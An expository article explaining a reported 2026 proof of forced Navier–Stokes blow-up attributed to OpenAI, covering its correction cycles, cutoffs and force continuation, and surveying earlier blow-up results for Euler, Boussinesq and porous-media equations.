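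The averaged error in the azimuthal and axial directions is equivalent to a small additional stress, which the primary pulses can supply if their amplitudes are changed slightly. Unlike the leading stress, this one need not lie inside the cone, because the squared amplitudes are already positive and can decrease as well as increase. A small change δ in an amplitude A changes its square by 2Aδ + δ², and the larger term, 2Aδ, has the same sign as δ.

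In the cone example, the two families had transports v₁ = (1.25, 0.75) and v₂ = (1.25, −0.75), and squared amplitudes 3 and 1. Suppose correcting the error requires an additional stress of (0, 0.03), whose direction lies outside the cone. This stress equals 0.02v₁ − 0.02v₂, so the amplitude of the first family, √3, must rise by 0.02/(2√3), or about 0.0058, and that of the second must fall by 0.01. The squares of these changes produce an unwanted stress of about (0.00017, −0.00005), roughly 170 times smaller than the added stress. This unwanted stress becomes part of the error in the next cycle.

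OpenAI always divides by the original amplitude A, whatever earlier cycles have added, so the proof needs no new square root or check that the accumulated stress is still inside the cone. The quotient goes smoothly to zero at the edges of the annulus, even though A vanishes there, because each additional stress goes to zero about as fast as the leading stress, while A goes to zero only like the square root of the leading stress.

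The error that varies on the torus needs a different correction. As pulses come and go, their transport rises above and falls below its average. The fluid can absorb the difference by speeding up and slowing down slightly, all around the ring at once. These changes in speed do not accumulate, because the difference averages to zero. The force is initially of order q^(−3/2−h) and varies over a time of about q^(1+h), so the resulting velocity is about q^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. This is smaller than the background velocity by a factor of q^h.

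To find this velocity, OpenAI writes the error as a sum of waves on the torus, each labelled by two whole numbers k₁ and k₂, and integrates in time. This divides each wave by 2πi times

(√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂.

Because √2 is irrational, the divisor is zero only when both whole numbers are zero, but it can be small. For k₁ = 12 and k₂ = −5 it is about −0.029. Small divisors could make the sum diverge, but for √2 they shrink no faster than one over the size of the whole numbers, and the amplitudes of the waves in a smooth error shrink faster than one over any power of that size. The sum therefore converges. It has a few fewer derivatives than the error, but a smooth error has infinitely many, so the sum is smooth too.

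Five equations control the integrals across the annulus. The pressure and the stress are both found by integrating outwards from the axis, so a tail of pressure or stress extends into the exterior unless these integrals vanish. The three relevant quantities are the net pressure difference across the annulus and the excess azimuthal and axial momentum crossing a horizontal plane. Because momentum is conserved, the total azimuthal error across the annulus at each height equals the rate at which the azimuthal excess changes with height. A similar identity holds for the axial error.

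The correction adds three bumps of azimuthal velocity and two of axial velocity in a reserved part of the annulus. The bumps must satisfy five equations. Three make the correction cancel the three quantities to leading order, and the other two ensure that it adds no total angular momentum and no net flow along the axis. As with the ripples, the equations have a solution because the integrals involve different powers of the radius.

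The position on the torus depends on radius, so the integrand in each of these radial integrals oscillates rapidly across the annulus. Forcing the result to vanish outside the annulus leaves a small remainder. OpenAI shows that this remainder is flat by integrating by parts as many times as necessary. Each integration gains a factor of q^(h/100,000), so for h = 1/200, gaining one extra power of q takes 20 million integrations by parts.

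The proof permits any finite number of them because the functions involved have derivatives of every order. The pressure changes whenever the velocity does, so OpenAI recomputes it after every operation. Lei and Ren simplify the bookkeeping by recomputing it only once per cycle.

### Two thousand cycles for one power of q

Every correction creates new errors. For example, a new wave interacts with the old ones and changes the average stress. The cycle makes progress because the new errors are smaller than those it removes. The table gives the minimum gain that OpenAI obtains for each kind of error, where a gain of 1 means a factor of q^h.

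| Error | Correction | Gain, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillates around the ring | New waves | 0.4 |
| Survives averaging over the ring and the torus | Signed amplitude changes | 0.17 |
| Constant around the ring, varying on the torus | Small axisymmetric changes of speed | 1 |
| Nonzero integrals across the annulus | Five velocity bumps | 0.9 |

The smallest gain comes from the interaction of the amplitude changes with waves from earlier corrections. OpenAI rounds it down and uses a gain of 1/10 for the whole cycle. An opening round of the last two corrections sets the starting value, so the exponent σ_j that measures the decay after j cycles satisfies

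σ₀ = 1/5,  σ_(j+1) = σ_j + 1/10.

Apart from flat terms and powers of the logarithm of q, the derivatives of the residual up to order m are then at most a constant times

q^(hσ_j − K_m).

K_m accounts for the loss from taking m derivatives and the residual's initial growth. It does not depend on j, so for any given m, enough cycles will overcome it.

With h = 1/200, each cycle multiplies the bound on the residual by q^(1/2000), which reduces it by 0.7% when q = 10⁻⁶. Gaining one extra power of q therefore takes 2,000 cycles. The bound starts out near q^(−3/2), so the estimates need a little over 3,000 cycles to show that the force stays finite. Bounding each additional time derivative takes about 2,000 more.

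The proof shows by induction that another cycle is always possible, so nobody has to carry the cycles out. The induction works even if each cycle gains only a tiny amount.

Every finite stage of the induction exists for the same range of q. If each cycle worked only in a smaller neighbourhood of the singular point than the last, infinitely many cycles might leave no neighbourhood at all. OpenAI keeps the range the same by fixing the background, the primary amplitudes and the methods for solving the linear equations before the first cycle. Later cycles only solve the same linear equations with new errors as input, although the constants in the estimates may grow from cycle to cycle.

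### Adding infinitely many corrections

Any finite number of cycles controls only finitely many derivatives of the force. To control all of them, the flow has to include every correction, but the infinite sum of corrections need not converge because the constants may grow very quickly. The background series has the same problem.

A simpler series shows the way around it. The sum

1! x + 2! x² + 3! x³ + …

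diverges for every x other than zero. Let χ be a smooth function that equals one up to ½ and zero beyond 1, and multiply the nth term by χ(aₙx), with aₙ = 2ⁿ n!. The nth term now vanishes once x exceeds 1/aₙ. At x = 0.01, for example, the first three terms are present in full and all the others are zero. Wherever the nth term is present, n! x is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so the term is at most 2⁻ⁿ xⁿ⁻¹. The terms are now easy to add, and close to zero any chosen number of them appear unchanged.

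OpenAI again applies the cutoffs to the vector potentials, multiplying the jth correction's potential by χ(a_j q), with a_j growing fast enough to control the derivatives as well. In the estimate, OpenAI uses half of the power of q that the correction has gained to absorb the constant. Near any point away from the singularity, only finitely many corrections are nonzero, so the sum is smooth there.

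Differentiating the cutoff χ(a_j q) with respect to q produces a factor of a_j. The derivative is nonzero only where a_j q is at most 1, so the factor is at most 1/q there, however large a_j is.

We still have to show that the complete sum has a flat residual. For any derivative and any power N, we can choose a finite stage at which that derivative of the residual is smaller than q^N near the singular point. If the stage is late enough, the remaining corrections and their derivatives are so small there that adding them changes this derivative by less than a constant times q^N. The same derivative of the complete sum's residual is therefore also bounded by a constant times q^N. A larger N may need a later stage and a smaller neighbourhood, but flatness only requires a bound for each N separately.

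OpenAI sums the background series by the same method before adding the waves. None of these additions removes the blow-up, because the corrections from the cycle stay inside the annulus and the corrections to the background are smaller than the leading flow by at least a factor of q^(2h).

### Cutting the flow off in space and time

The flow constructed so far exists only at small values of q, and its outer rotation extends indefinitely far from the axis. To confine it, OpenAI writes the velocity as the curl of a vector potential 𝐀 plus a pure rotation B e_θ, where e_θ is the unit vector around the axis and B does not depend on the angle. A smooth cutoff c, which equals one near the singular point, then multiplies each piece:

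u = ∇×(c𝐀) + cB e_θ,  p = c p_loc.

Here p_loc is the pressure before the cutoff. Both terms of u are incompressible, the second because neither c nor B varies around the axis.

Cutting off the flow requires an extra force. If u_loc is the velocity before the cutoff, the additional terms include

(∂ₜc − Δc) u_loc,  p_loc ∇c,  (c² − c)(u_loc·∇)u_loc.

The last of these arises because advection is quadratic. Where c = ½, for example, the fluid moves at about half its original speed but has only a quarter of the original advection. All the additional terms vanish where c = 1, which includes a neighbourhood of the singular point. They act only in the transition region, where c changes from one to zero.

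They are smooth up to t = 1 if the flow is, and the flow's smoothness follows from its behavior at fixed points away from the origin as t approaches 1. If such a point lies above or below the middle plane, q stays positive there even at t = 1, so only finitely many corrections and pulse scales ever reach it, and each has finite limits.

q tends to zero on the middle plane, but the annulus shrinks towards the axis like √τ, so the point eventually lies in the exterior. The rotating flow there solves the equations exactly without a force and remains smooth through t = 1.

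Cao and colleagues use a cutoff of this kind to insert shrunken copies of the singularity into other flows. The cutoff makes the given flow's velocity zero where the copy is placed, so advection produces no cross terms between the two and the total force stays smooth.

### Continuing the force past t = 1

Every derivative of the force now has a limit as t approaches 1, uniformly in space. These limits are zero at the origin because the residual is flat there, but they are generally nonzero in the transition region because the force there is still confining a moving fluid. Setting f = 0 for all t > 1 could therefore make the force jump at t = 1.

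Let F_j(x) be the limit of the jth time derivative of f. The natural continuation would be the Taylor series in the time σ = t − 1 after the singularity, but that series may diverge. OpenAI uses shrinking cutoffs once more and defines

f(x, 1 + σ) = ∑ χ₀(b_jσ) (σ^j / j!) F_j(x), summed over j = 0, 1, 2, …

The function χ₀ equals one near zero and is zero from 1 onwards. The whole numbers b_j increase fast enough for the sum and all its derivatives to converge. Each cutoff equals one near σ = 0, so the jth time derivative of the sum at σ = 0 is F_j. Every derivative from the right therefore matches the limit from the left, and f is smooth through t = 1. Since each b_j is at least 1, the force is zero from t = 2 onwards.

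The formula for t > 1 contains only the limits of the force, so the proof does not need to construct any motion of the fluid after the singularity.

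## Earlier routes to a singularity: profiles, computation and modified equations

Before 2026 nobody had found a Navier–Stokes singularity, but several theorems restricted what one could look like. Most of them assume that no force acts, so they do not strictly apply to OpenAI's flow. The flow's core still meets the main growth conditions, by margins that depend only on the small exponent h.

### Growth conditions

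The theorem of Caffarelli, Kohn and Nirenberg permits an isolated singular point like the one in the new flow. In the form OpenAI cites, it means we can cover all the singular points with cylinders in space and time, each with some radius a and duration a², whose radii add up to as little as we like.

There is also a local test. Take a cylinder of radius a that ends at a singular point. With the pressure suitably normalised, the quantity

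a⁻² ∬ (|u|³ + |p|^(3/2)) dx dt

must stay above a fixed positive constant however small a is. Seregin (2011), in *A certain necessary condition of potential blow up for Navier-Stokes equations*, uses this test, and he also lists Leray's lower bounds from 1934. Write ‖u‖ₘ for (∫|u|^m dx)^(1/m). Leray proved that in an unforced blow-up, for every m > 3, this norm is at least a constant times τ^(−(m−3)/(2m)). As m goes to infinity the norm becomes the largest speed, which must grow at least like τ^(−1/2).

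At m = 3 Leray's exponent is zero, so his bound does not show that the norm grows. Escauriaza, Seregin and Šverák proved that an unforced flow stays smooth as long as its L³ norm stays bounded. They magnified the flow around a supposed singular point. If the norm stayed bounded, the magnified flows would approach a limit that is at rest at its final moment. A backward uniqueness theorem then shows that the limit was at rest earlier too, which contradicts the local test. Seregin strengthened the result in 2011 by proving that the L³ norm must tend to infinity as the singularity approaches, so it cannot keep returning to moderate values.

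One more condition involves the vorticity ω. The time integral of (∫|ω|² dx)² must be infinite.

The core has volume τ^(3/2−h), speed τ^(−1/2−h) and velocity gradient τ^(−1−h), up to constants. These scales give the last column of the table.

| Quantity | Requirement | OpenAI's core |
|---|---|---|
| Largest speed | At least τ^(−1/2) | τ^(−1/2−h) |
| ‖u‖ₘ for m > 3 | At least τ^(−(m−3)/(2m)) | Larger than this by a factor of τ^(−h(1+1/m)) |
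| ‖u‖₃ | Tends to infinity | τ^(−4h/3) |
| (∫\|ω\|² dx)² | Infinite time integral | τ^(−1−6h) |
| Local test | Stays above a positive constant | At least a^(−6h) |

All the margins vanish at h = 0. With h = 0.005, the L³ norm rises by only about 10% between τ = 1 and τ = 10⁻⁶, and does not rise tenfold until τ = 10⁻¹⁵⁰. *Localized quantitative estimates and potential blow-up rates for the Navier-Stokes equations* (2022) reports that researchers have tracked the L³ norm of computed axisymmetric flows as a sign of possible blow-up. In a simulation of the new flow, however, that norm would have looked almost constant.

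Known lower bounds allow even slower growth. In *Quantitative bounds for critically bounded solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations*, Tao (2019) proved that the L³ norm must reach at least (log log log 1/τ)^c, for some c > 0, at a sequence of times approaching the singularity. For axisymmetric flows, later work cited in *Quantitative bounds for bounded solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations* (2024) removes one of the three logarithms. Any negative power of τ grows faster than both bounds as τ approaches 0.

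### Exact self-similarity and axial symmetry

The simplest singularity one could hope for keeps exactly the same shape:

u(x, t) = τ^(−1/2) U(x/√τ).

Leray raised the possibility of a self-similar singularity, but later mathematicians proved that none exists, as Koch, Nadirashvili and colleagues (2007) note in *Liouville theorems for the Navier-Stokes equations and applications*. Lei and Ren describe OpenAI's background as approximately self-similar, so the theorem does not rule it out. The core's speed and height contain an extra factor τ^(−h), which keeps the core from ever settling on a fixed profile U.

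Koch and colleagues also studied axisymmetric flows by magnifying them near the points of greatest speed, choosing the scale to keep the magnified speed bounded. The limit is a flow that has existed for all past time. If the original flow's speed is at most a constant times τ^(−1/2), known as a Type I bound, a maximum principle forces this limit to be trivial, so no singularity can form. Chen, Strain, Tsai and Yau independently reached similar results. Seregin (2024) writes in *A note on potential Type II blowups of axisymmetric solutions* that only faster, Type II blow-up remains to be studied in the axisymmetric case.

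OpenAI's flow is Type II, but that alone would not have been enough for a singularity. After the proof appeared, Constantin and colleagues proved that an axisymmetric flow stays smooth if the force has bounded second derivatives and the velocity and its first two derivatives obey the same bounds as the angular average of OpenAI's flow. This result, like the growth of angular momentum in the core, shows that the singularity depends on the waves.

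### Outrunning viscosity

Many earlier attempts aimed for a singularity so fast that friction would not matter. Suppose the flow concentrates in a region of width τ^γ when a time τ remains, and crosses that region in a time of about τ. Its speed is then about τ^(γ−1) and its energy about

τ^(2γ−2) · τ^(3γ) = τ^(5γ−2),

which stays bounded only if γ is at least 2/5. Friction needs a time of τ^(2γ) to act, which is much longer than τ if γ < 1/2. An Euler singularity with γ between 2/5 and 1/2 would therefore be a promising start. One could find it without viscosity and then add viscosity as a small disturbance. For compressible fluids this plan works, and mathematicians have turned imploding Euler flows into imploding viscous ones.

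Seven months before OpenAI's announcement, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) ruled out much of this approach for incompressible fluids in *On putative self-similarity for incompressible 3D Euler*. They proved that a smooth axisymmetric self-similar Euler profile must have γ ≥ 1/2. The same bound holds without axial symmetry if the rescaled flow moves away from each of its stagnation points. Kelvin's circulation theorem suggests why 1/2 is special. The circulation around a loop that moves with the fluid is constant, and it scales as speed times length, which is τ^(2γ−1). If a loop has nonzero circulation and keeps roughly the same size in the rescaled flow, then γ must be 1/2.

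At γ = 1/2, friction is as strong as advection, so one cannot leave it out and add it back later. OpenAI's proof works at this threshold and includes radial friction in the profile equations from the start.

Tao had shown in 2014 how a flow might outrun friction, at the price of changing the equation. He began with a dyadic model, with one amplitude Xₙ for each length scale. For parameters that imitate three-dimensional Navier–Stokes, it is

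dXₙ/dt = −λ^(4n/5) Xₙ + λ^(n−1) Xₙ₋₁² − λⁿ Xₙ Xₙ₊₁.

The first term is friction. The other two bring energy in from the next larger scale and pass it on to the next smaller one. Scale n + 1 starts passing energy on before scale n has finished delivering it, so the energy spreads over many scales and friction has time to dissipate it. For λ = 2^(5/2) and nonnegative starting values, other mathematicians had proved that this model never blows up.

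Tao addressed this by using four amplitudes per scale and connecting them like parts of a circuit. "Pumps" move energy from one amplitude to another, "amplifiers" use one amplitude to make a second grow exponentially, and "rotors" use one amplitude to exchange energy between two others. Together they hold the energy at one scale for a while and then release it abruptly, so each transfer is nearly complete before the next begins. Each new stage is smaller by a factor of 1 + ε₀ and faster by a factor of (1 + ε₀)^(5/2), which corresponds to γ = 2/5, the fastest concentration that bounded energy allows.

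To turn the circuit into a fluid-like equation, he replaced the advection term, including its pressure, with an average of rotated, rescaled and filtered copies of itself. The averaged term still conserves energy and obeys the same standard estimates as the original. Without forcing, the altered equation has a solution that starts from a smooth velocity and blows up. But the averaging keeps only the interactions that help the circuit, suppressing others that might disrupt it.

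Tao also proposed a programme for the true equations: building logic gates out of ideal fluid and assembling them into a machine that makes a smaller, faster copy of itself. Nobody had designed the gates. He warned that what a gate can do is limited because real Euler flow also conserves helicity, a measure of how vortex lines twist and link, and carries those lines along with the fluid.

OpenAI's pulses resemble Tao's amplifiers in that the background triggers their exponential growth. In Tao's singularity, a large share of the energy follows the flow down to small scales, and at a width of 10⁻⁶ friction acts about 1,000 times more slowly than the flow. In OpenAI's core at the same width, with h = 0.005, friction acts only 1.15 times more slowly than the flow, and the energy is of order 10⁻⁶. OpenAI also keeps the true advection term, so every interaction that Tao could switch off has to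 be estimated. Unlike OpenAI's proof, Tao's does not need a force.

### Walls and computer-assisted proofs

The Euler equations had a convincing candidate for blow-up by 2013. As Quanta Magazine recounts, Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated fluid in a cylinder, with the top and bottom halves of the fluid spinning in opposite directions. The vorticity grew rapidly at the cylinder's wall. Jiajie Chen and Hou later proved that blow-up occurs in such a cylinder, for smooth initial data with finite energy and a flow that repeats along the axis. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) stresses that this theorem assumes a solid wall.

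Proofs of this kind start from a profile found numerically. In coordinates that shrink with the flow, and with s = log(1/τ) as the new time, the singularity lies infinitely far in the future and the profile is almost a steady state. The task is to prove that an exact solution stays close to it forever. In simplified form, the distance E between the two satisfies

dE/ds ≤ −aE + bE² + ε,

where a is the damping rate, b measures the nonlinear effects and ε is the error of the computed profile. If 4bε < a², a solution that starts close enough stays close. With a = 0.1 and b = 10, for instance, ε must be below 0.00025. The computer's job is to establish such constants rigorously, using interval arithmetic, which replaces each rounded number with a range that certainly contains the true value.

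OpenAI's proof also has an approximate profile in shrinking coordinates, but it needs no stability argument, because the remaining error becomes part of the force instead of disturbing the flow. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already used forcing in their Euler constructions.

Even an accurate numerical profile would not have given a smooth force. For γ = 1/2, each main term in the momentum equation grows like τ^(−3/2). If the profile satisfies its equation with a relative error of 10⁻⁵, the force needed at τ = 10⁻⁶ is about 10⁻⁵ · 10⁹ = 10,000, and it tends to infinity as τ → 0. Computing the profile to more digits would delay this growth but not prevent it. This is why OpenAI constructs the profile analytically and uses corrections that reduce the error by powers of q.

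### Rough initial data

Tarek Elgindi removed the wall in 2021 by giving up smoothness. His Euler flow fills all of space, and its velocity is of class C^(1,α) for a small α > 0. This means that the velocity gradient exists, but its values at nearby points x and y may differ by as much as a constant multiple of |x − y|^α.

The flow is axisymmetric and has no rotation around the axis, so its only vorticity is azimuthal. Under the Euler equations, the ratio ω_θ/r stays constant along each fluid particle's path. In a smooth flow, ω_θ vanishes at the axis at least as fast as r, so the ratio starts out bounded and remains so, which prevents blow-up. In a C^(1,α) flow, ω_θ can behave like r^α near the axis, in which case the ratio behaves like r^(α−1) and is infinite at the axis from the beginning.

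In 2026 Steve Shkoller extended the result to every α between 0 and 1/3. The companion papers *Asymptotically Self-Similar Blowup for 3D Incompressible Euler with $C^{1,1/3-}$ Velocity I* and *II* (both 2026) did the same by a different method. According to part II, the width of the singular region shrinks like τ^c with c ≈ 8/(9ε), where ε = 1/3 − α. At α = 0.32 the leading formula gives c ≈ 67, which is so far above 1/2 that friction would overwhelm the flow.

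This approach cannot in any case be extended to Navier–Stokes, because viscous axisymmetric flows without rotation stay smooth, as Koch and colleagues note. OpenAI's vortex is smooth at every time before the singularity, and rotation is essential to it.

According to Constantin and colleagues, all the self-similar incompressible singularities reported up to early 2026 shared "a remnant of compression", which came from either a boundary or non-smooth vorticity.

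### Neural-network searches

A simulation that steps forward in time tends to find only stable singularities, because even tiny errors push the flow away from an unstable one. Solving the profile equation directly avoids this problem. In a physics-informed neural network, the network is the formula for the profile, and training adjusts it until it satisfies the equation with only a small error at many sample points.

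In September 2025 a team that included Google DeepMind researchers used such networks to find families of unstable singularities in the Euler equations with a boundary and in a model of flow through porous material. None of the solutions was for the Navier–Stokes equations. According to the abstract, reproduced in a Lean forum thread started by Nguyễn (2025), *DeepMind and Navier Stokes*, a simple empirical formula relates the blow-up rate to the number of unstable directions, and researchers did not expect stable singularities in the boundary-free Euler and Navier–Stokes problems. The networks had at most tens of thousands of parameters, and about three hours on one graphics processor could reduce the largest error to 10⁻⁸.

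A year later Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026), in *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$*, presented a candidate singularity for the unforced Euler equations without a boundary. It is axisymmetric, rotates, and drifts along the axis as it shrinks. They fixed the exponent at γ = 1/2, and when they made it a trainable parameter instead, it settled close to the same value. After converting the network to piecewise polynomials, they proved that the largest error in the profile equations is of order 10⁻³.

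The training failed whenever the top half of the flow was required to mirror the bottom half. OpenAI's vortex also lacks this symmetry, in its case because the waves need axial shear near the middle plane. This suggests that researchers may have missed some candidates for blow-up by habitually imposing mirror symmetry, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

Their work also gives a reason to distrust simulations that find no singularity. Hou and colleagues had earlier studied a family of equations in which a parameter sets the strength of advection, from 0 to its full Euler value of 1. Their simulations showed a travelling singularity up to 0.3 but not at 0.4. Ganeshram and colleagues found approximate profiles over the entire range, so singular solutions may exist even at values where the simulations did not find them.

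The candidate is not yet a theorem because its stability has not been proved. In *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$*, Duruisseaux, Ganeshram and colleagues (2026) reduce the stability proof to a long but finite list of inequalities for a computer to certify, though some of the estimates may need sharpening first. Stability is hardest to prove at two stagnation points of the rescaled flow, one on the axis and one away from it, where disturbances can linger. Even a complete proof would not carry over to Navier–Stokes, because at γ = 1/2 viscosity changes the profile. A separate 2026 manuscript instead proves unforced Euler blow-up by adding layers of oscillations.

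### Non-uniqueness under a singular force

In 2022, Albritton, Brué and Colombo constructed two solutions under one force. They used the force in a similar way to OpenAI's proof, but reached a different conclusion. They designed a vortex that starts at a point and spreads, with a velocity of the form t^(−1/2) V(x/√t), and took its residual in the Navier–Stokes equations as the force. The vortex is an unstable steady state in coordinates that expand with it. One solution is the vortex itself, and the other departs from it along the unstable direction. The difference between them shrinks to zero as t → 0, so they coincide at the initial time.

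This works only because the force is singular at the start. Its size at a point is about t^(−3/2), but it acts in a volume of t^(3/2), so its square-integrated size is

t^(−3/2) · t^(3/4) = t^(−3/4).

The integral of t^(−3/4) from t = 0 is finite, which is enough for weak solutions of bounded energy but much weaker than the smoothness the prize problem requires.

Both constructions start with a chosen vortex in similarity coordinates, define the force by the residual, and rely on an instability. Albritton, Brué and Colombo use the instability to produce a second solution that diverges from the first, whereas OpenAI uses it to amplify the pulses.

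## Forced blow-up before September 2026, and the Euler results

Before OpenAI's announcement, Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and their collaborators had been building singularities without a self-similar profile. They stack oscillating layers of motion, each far finer than the one before, and use the flow of the earlier layers to make the next one grow. *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (Laín-Sanclemente, 2026) explains that a profile controls the flow at every scale near the singular point, whereas layers control it only at an infinite sequence of separate scales.

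Working with Fan Zheng, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa developed an early version that needed no force but started from a velocity of class C^(1,α). They then added a force to reach smoother flows.

### Layers and errors

Write the velocity as u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …, and let Uₙ be the sum of the first n layers. Every Uₙ has to solve the equations under a force of its own. For Euler, subtracting the equation for Uₙ₋₁ from the equation for Uₙ gives

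∂ₜuₙ + (Uₙ₋₁·∇)uₙ + (uₙ·∇)Uₙ₋₁ + (uₙ·∇)uₙ + ∇pₙ = fₙ.

The term (uₙ·∇)uₙ makes this as hard as the original problem. The method therefore gives each layer a shape for which that term nearly vanishes, such as a wave whose fluid moves parallel to its crests. The remaining terms are linear in uₙ. Layer n is also so small that Uₙ₋₁ varies almost linearly across it, which reduces the problem to ordinary differential equations for the layer's position, deformation and strength. The force fₙ absorbs the errors from these approximations.

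The force also creates each layer in turn, and the previous layer then makes the new one grow. Tao (2026) notes that the fine oscillations hardly affect the coarse ones.

### One amplification step

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa (2023), in *Blow-up for the incompressible 3D-Euler equations*, start with a flow whose velocity near the origin is about (x₁, −x₂, 0). Fluid comes in along the x₂ direction and leaves along the x₁ direction. They add a small layer of width 1/λ around the origin. If we ignore the layer's effect on itself, the x₁ component of its vorticity satisfies

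∂ₜω₁ + x₁∂₁ω₁ − x₂∂₂ω₁ = ω₁,

and the solution is

ω₁(x, t) = eᵗ g(λe⁻ᵗx₁, λeᵗx₂, λx₃),

where g is the layer's initial shape. The flow stretches the layer along x₁ and squeezes it along x₂, and the vorticity grows exponentially. This is vortex stretching in its simplest form. If the background strain, the rate of stretching, is A instead of 1, the vorticity grows like e^(At). The grown layer produces a much stronger straining flow at the origin, and a still smaller layer can grow there.

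Infinitely many steps fit into a finite time because each one is faster than the last. Suppose, leaving out constants, that each new layer starts with vorticity 1 and grows under a strain Aₙ until it reaches Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ². This takes time 2 ln(Aₙ)/Aₙ. Starting from A₁ = 10, the first three steps last about 0.46, 0.09 and 0.002, and all the steps together last about 0.55. A layer that starts a thousand times weaker needs only 6.9/Aₙ more time, so the force that creates it can be very small.

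The neglected self-interaction is the difficulty, because a layer that is both tiny and strong would normally have a large effect on itself. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had to find layers in which most of this effect cancels.

### How smooth the force could be made

As with OpenAI's pulses, the errors that the force must cancel can be small and still vary too quickly for the force to be smooth. Laín-Sanclemente gives an example in which layer n has velocity aₙ = exp(−eⁿ) and frequency kₙ = exp(eⁿ). One of the errors in the vorticity equation is then about aₙ · aₙ₋₁kₙ₋₁², which is 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the third layer and 10⁻¹⁵ for the fourth. But taking a derivative multiplies the error by kₙ, giving about 1,600 for the third layer and 500 million for the fourth. A force that cancels this error therefore tends to zero at the singularity while its derivative becomes infinite.

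This is why the early theorems had forces of limited smoothness. In the 2023 Euler theorem, the force is C^(1,1/2−ε) for any chosen ε > 0, and it stays that smooth up to the singular time T. The velocity has finite energy and is C^(3,1/2) before T, and the time integral of its largest gradient diverges at T. Classical theory guarantees a solution for a short time under any C^(1,α) force, provided the initial velocity is equally smooth, so the singularity does not simply come from roughness in the force.

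With Zheng, the two then added friction weaker than real viscosity. The friction is written (−Δ)^α, where real viscosity has α = 1, and Lei and Ren describe the resulting theorem as covering only small α. The force is C^(1,ε) in space and may become unbounded at the singular time, as long as its C^(1,ε) norm has a finite time integral.

A rough estimate shows why ordinary viscosity, the case α = 1, is a serious obstacle for this method. Dissipation damps a layer of frequency k at a rate of about k^(2α). If k = 10⁶ and the background strain is 10⁴, ordinary viscosity damps the layer at a rate of about 10¹², and the layer can grow only if α is below 1/3. Later layers must also overcome this damping, so the permitted range of α depends on how fast the frequencies increase.

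Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa obtained a much smoother force in 2024 for the incompressible porous media equation, which describes fluid of varying density seeping through a material such as sand. Starting from smooth data, their solution blows up under a source whose spatial derivatives of every order stay bounded. They used better approximations for finer layers. In the general method, as Laín-Sanclemente explains it, extra sublayers cancel the roughest part of the force, and a more accurate Taylor approximation replaces the linear one. Repeating this a fixed number of times gives a force with finitely many derivatives, while increasing the number of repetitions from layer to layer makes the force smooth.

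That method requires a fairly regular force to begin with, and progress on other equations was slower. Córdoba, Laín-Sanclemente and Martínez-Zoroa (2025) treated the two-dimensional Boussinesq equations, in which small differences in density make the fluid rise or sink. Their force is of class C^(1,α) for α up to √(4/3) − 1, or about 0.155. In their flow, the position of each layer relative to the previous one obeys a pendulum-like equation. Deforming the density layers produces vorticity of only one sign, so the vorticity keeps accumulating even when the layers return to their earlier shape.

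### Smooth forces in 2026

On 7 September 2026, the day before OpenAI's announcement, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released blow-up theorems in which the force is smooth in space and time, up to and including the singular time. Tao wrote that earlier work on similar equations had got "not all the way to smooth".

*Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing*, by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, adapts the 2024 porous-media construction to a periodic square. The gradients of the density and velocity become infinite at t = 1, but the density itself has a continuous limit.

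In *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing*, Alpöge and Buckmaster start with fluid at rest, in which cold, heavy fluid lies above warm, light fluid near the origin. If a parcel of warm fluid moves up, it is lighter than its new surroundings and keeps rising. A temperature wave on such a background grows at the rate √A · sin φ, where A is the background's temperature gradient and φ is the angle between the wavevector and the vertical. A short wave can have a steep gradient even if its temperature hardly varies. For example, an amplitude of 0.001 and a wavenumber of 10⁶ give a gradient of 1,000. This steeper gradient makes the next wave grow faster.

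The growing wave also creates a shear that would interfere with the next wave. Alpöge and Buckmaster remove this shear by rotating the temperature gradient and the wave together until buoyancy reverses its effect on the wave's vorticity. They stop when the vorticity has returned to zero. The temperature gradient remains larger than before, and the next wave can start. In the limit, the temperature stays bounded, its gradient tends to infinity, and the vorticity becomes arbitrarily large at some times arbitrarily close to the singularity.

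Their Euler theorem holds on all of three-dimensional space. According to the porous-media paper, the flow is axisymmetric with swirl and starts from smooth, compactly supported initial data, and every derivative of the force stays bounded. OpenAI acknowledges that this result on forced Euler came first.

### Euler without a force

OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation* proves that a smooth, compactly supported initial velocity can lead to a singularity without any force. The velocity gradient becomes unbounded at a finite time, and the time integral of the largest vorticity diverges. The theorem does not establish that the speed becomes infinite. OpenAI's agents found this proof first, and OpenAI included it in the prompts for the agents working on Navier–Stokes.

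Without a force, each layer's errors have to disappear completely. OpenAI starts every stage from an exact smooth solution of the Euler equations and adds a localised wave of high frequency k. The wave's velocity is proportional to 1/k, but its gradient does not depend on k, so a wave that barely changes the velocity can still dominate the gradient. Corrections in successive powers of 1/k reduce the error, and a last correction removes what remains. This gives another exact solution, which the next stage starts from.

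Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026), in *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations*, work out the growth of such a wave in a simple model. Let σ be the shear of the preceding wave, and let a₁ and a₂ be the new wave's velocity across and along that shear. The older flow contributes a second coefficient ν, which measures how strongly it pushes fluid across the shear as the fluid moves along it. At first,

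da₁/dt = −2νa₂,  da₂/dt = −(σ − ν)a₁,

so the wave grows at the rate √(2ν(σ − ν)) if ν is positive and smaller than σ. With ν = 1 and σ = 100, the rate is about 14. With ν = 0, the wave would grow only in proportion to time, so exponential growth requires both the preceding wave and the older flow.

These equations also describe the simplest pulses in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. With ν = Ω and σ = −(Ω + rΩ′), the squared growth rate is −2Ω(2Ω + rΩ′), which is Rayleigh's formula for centrifugal instability.

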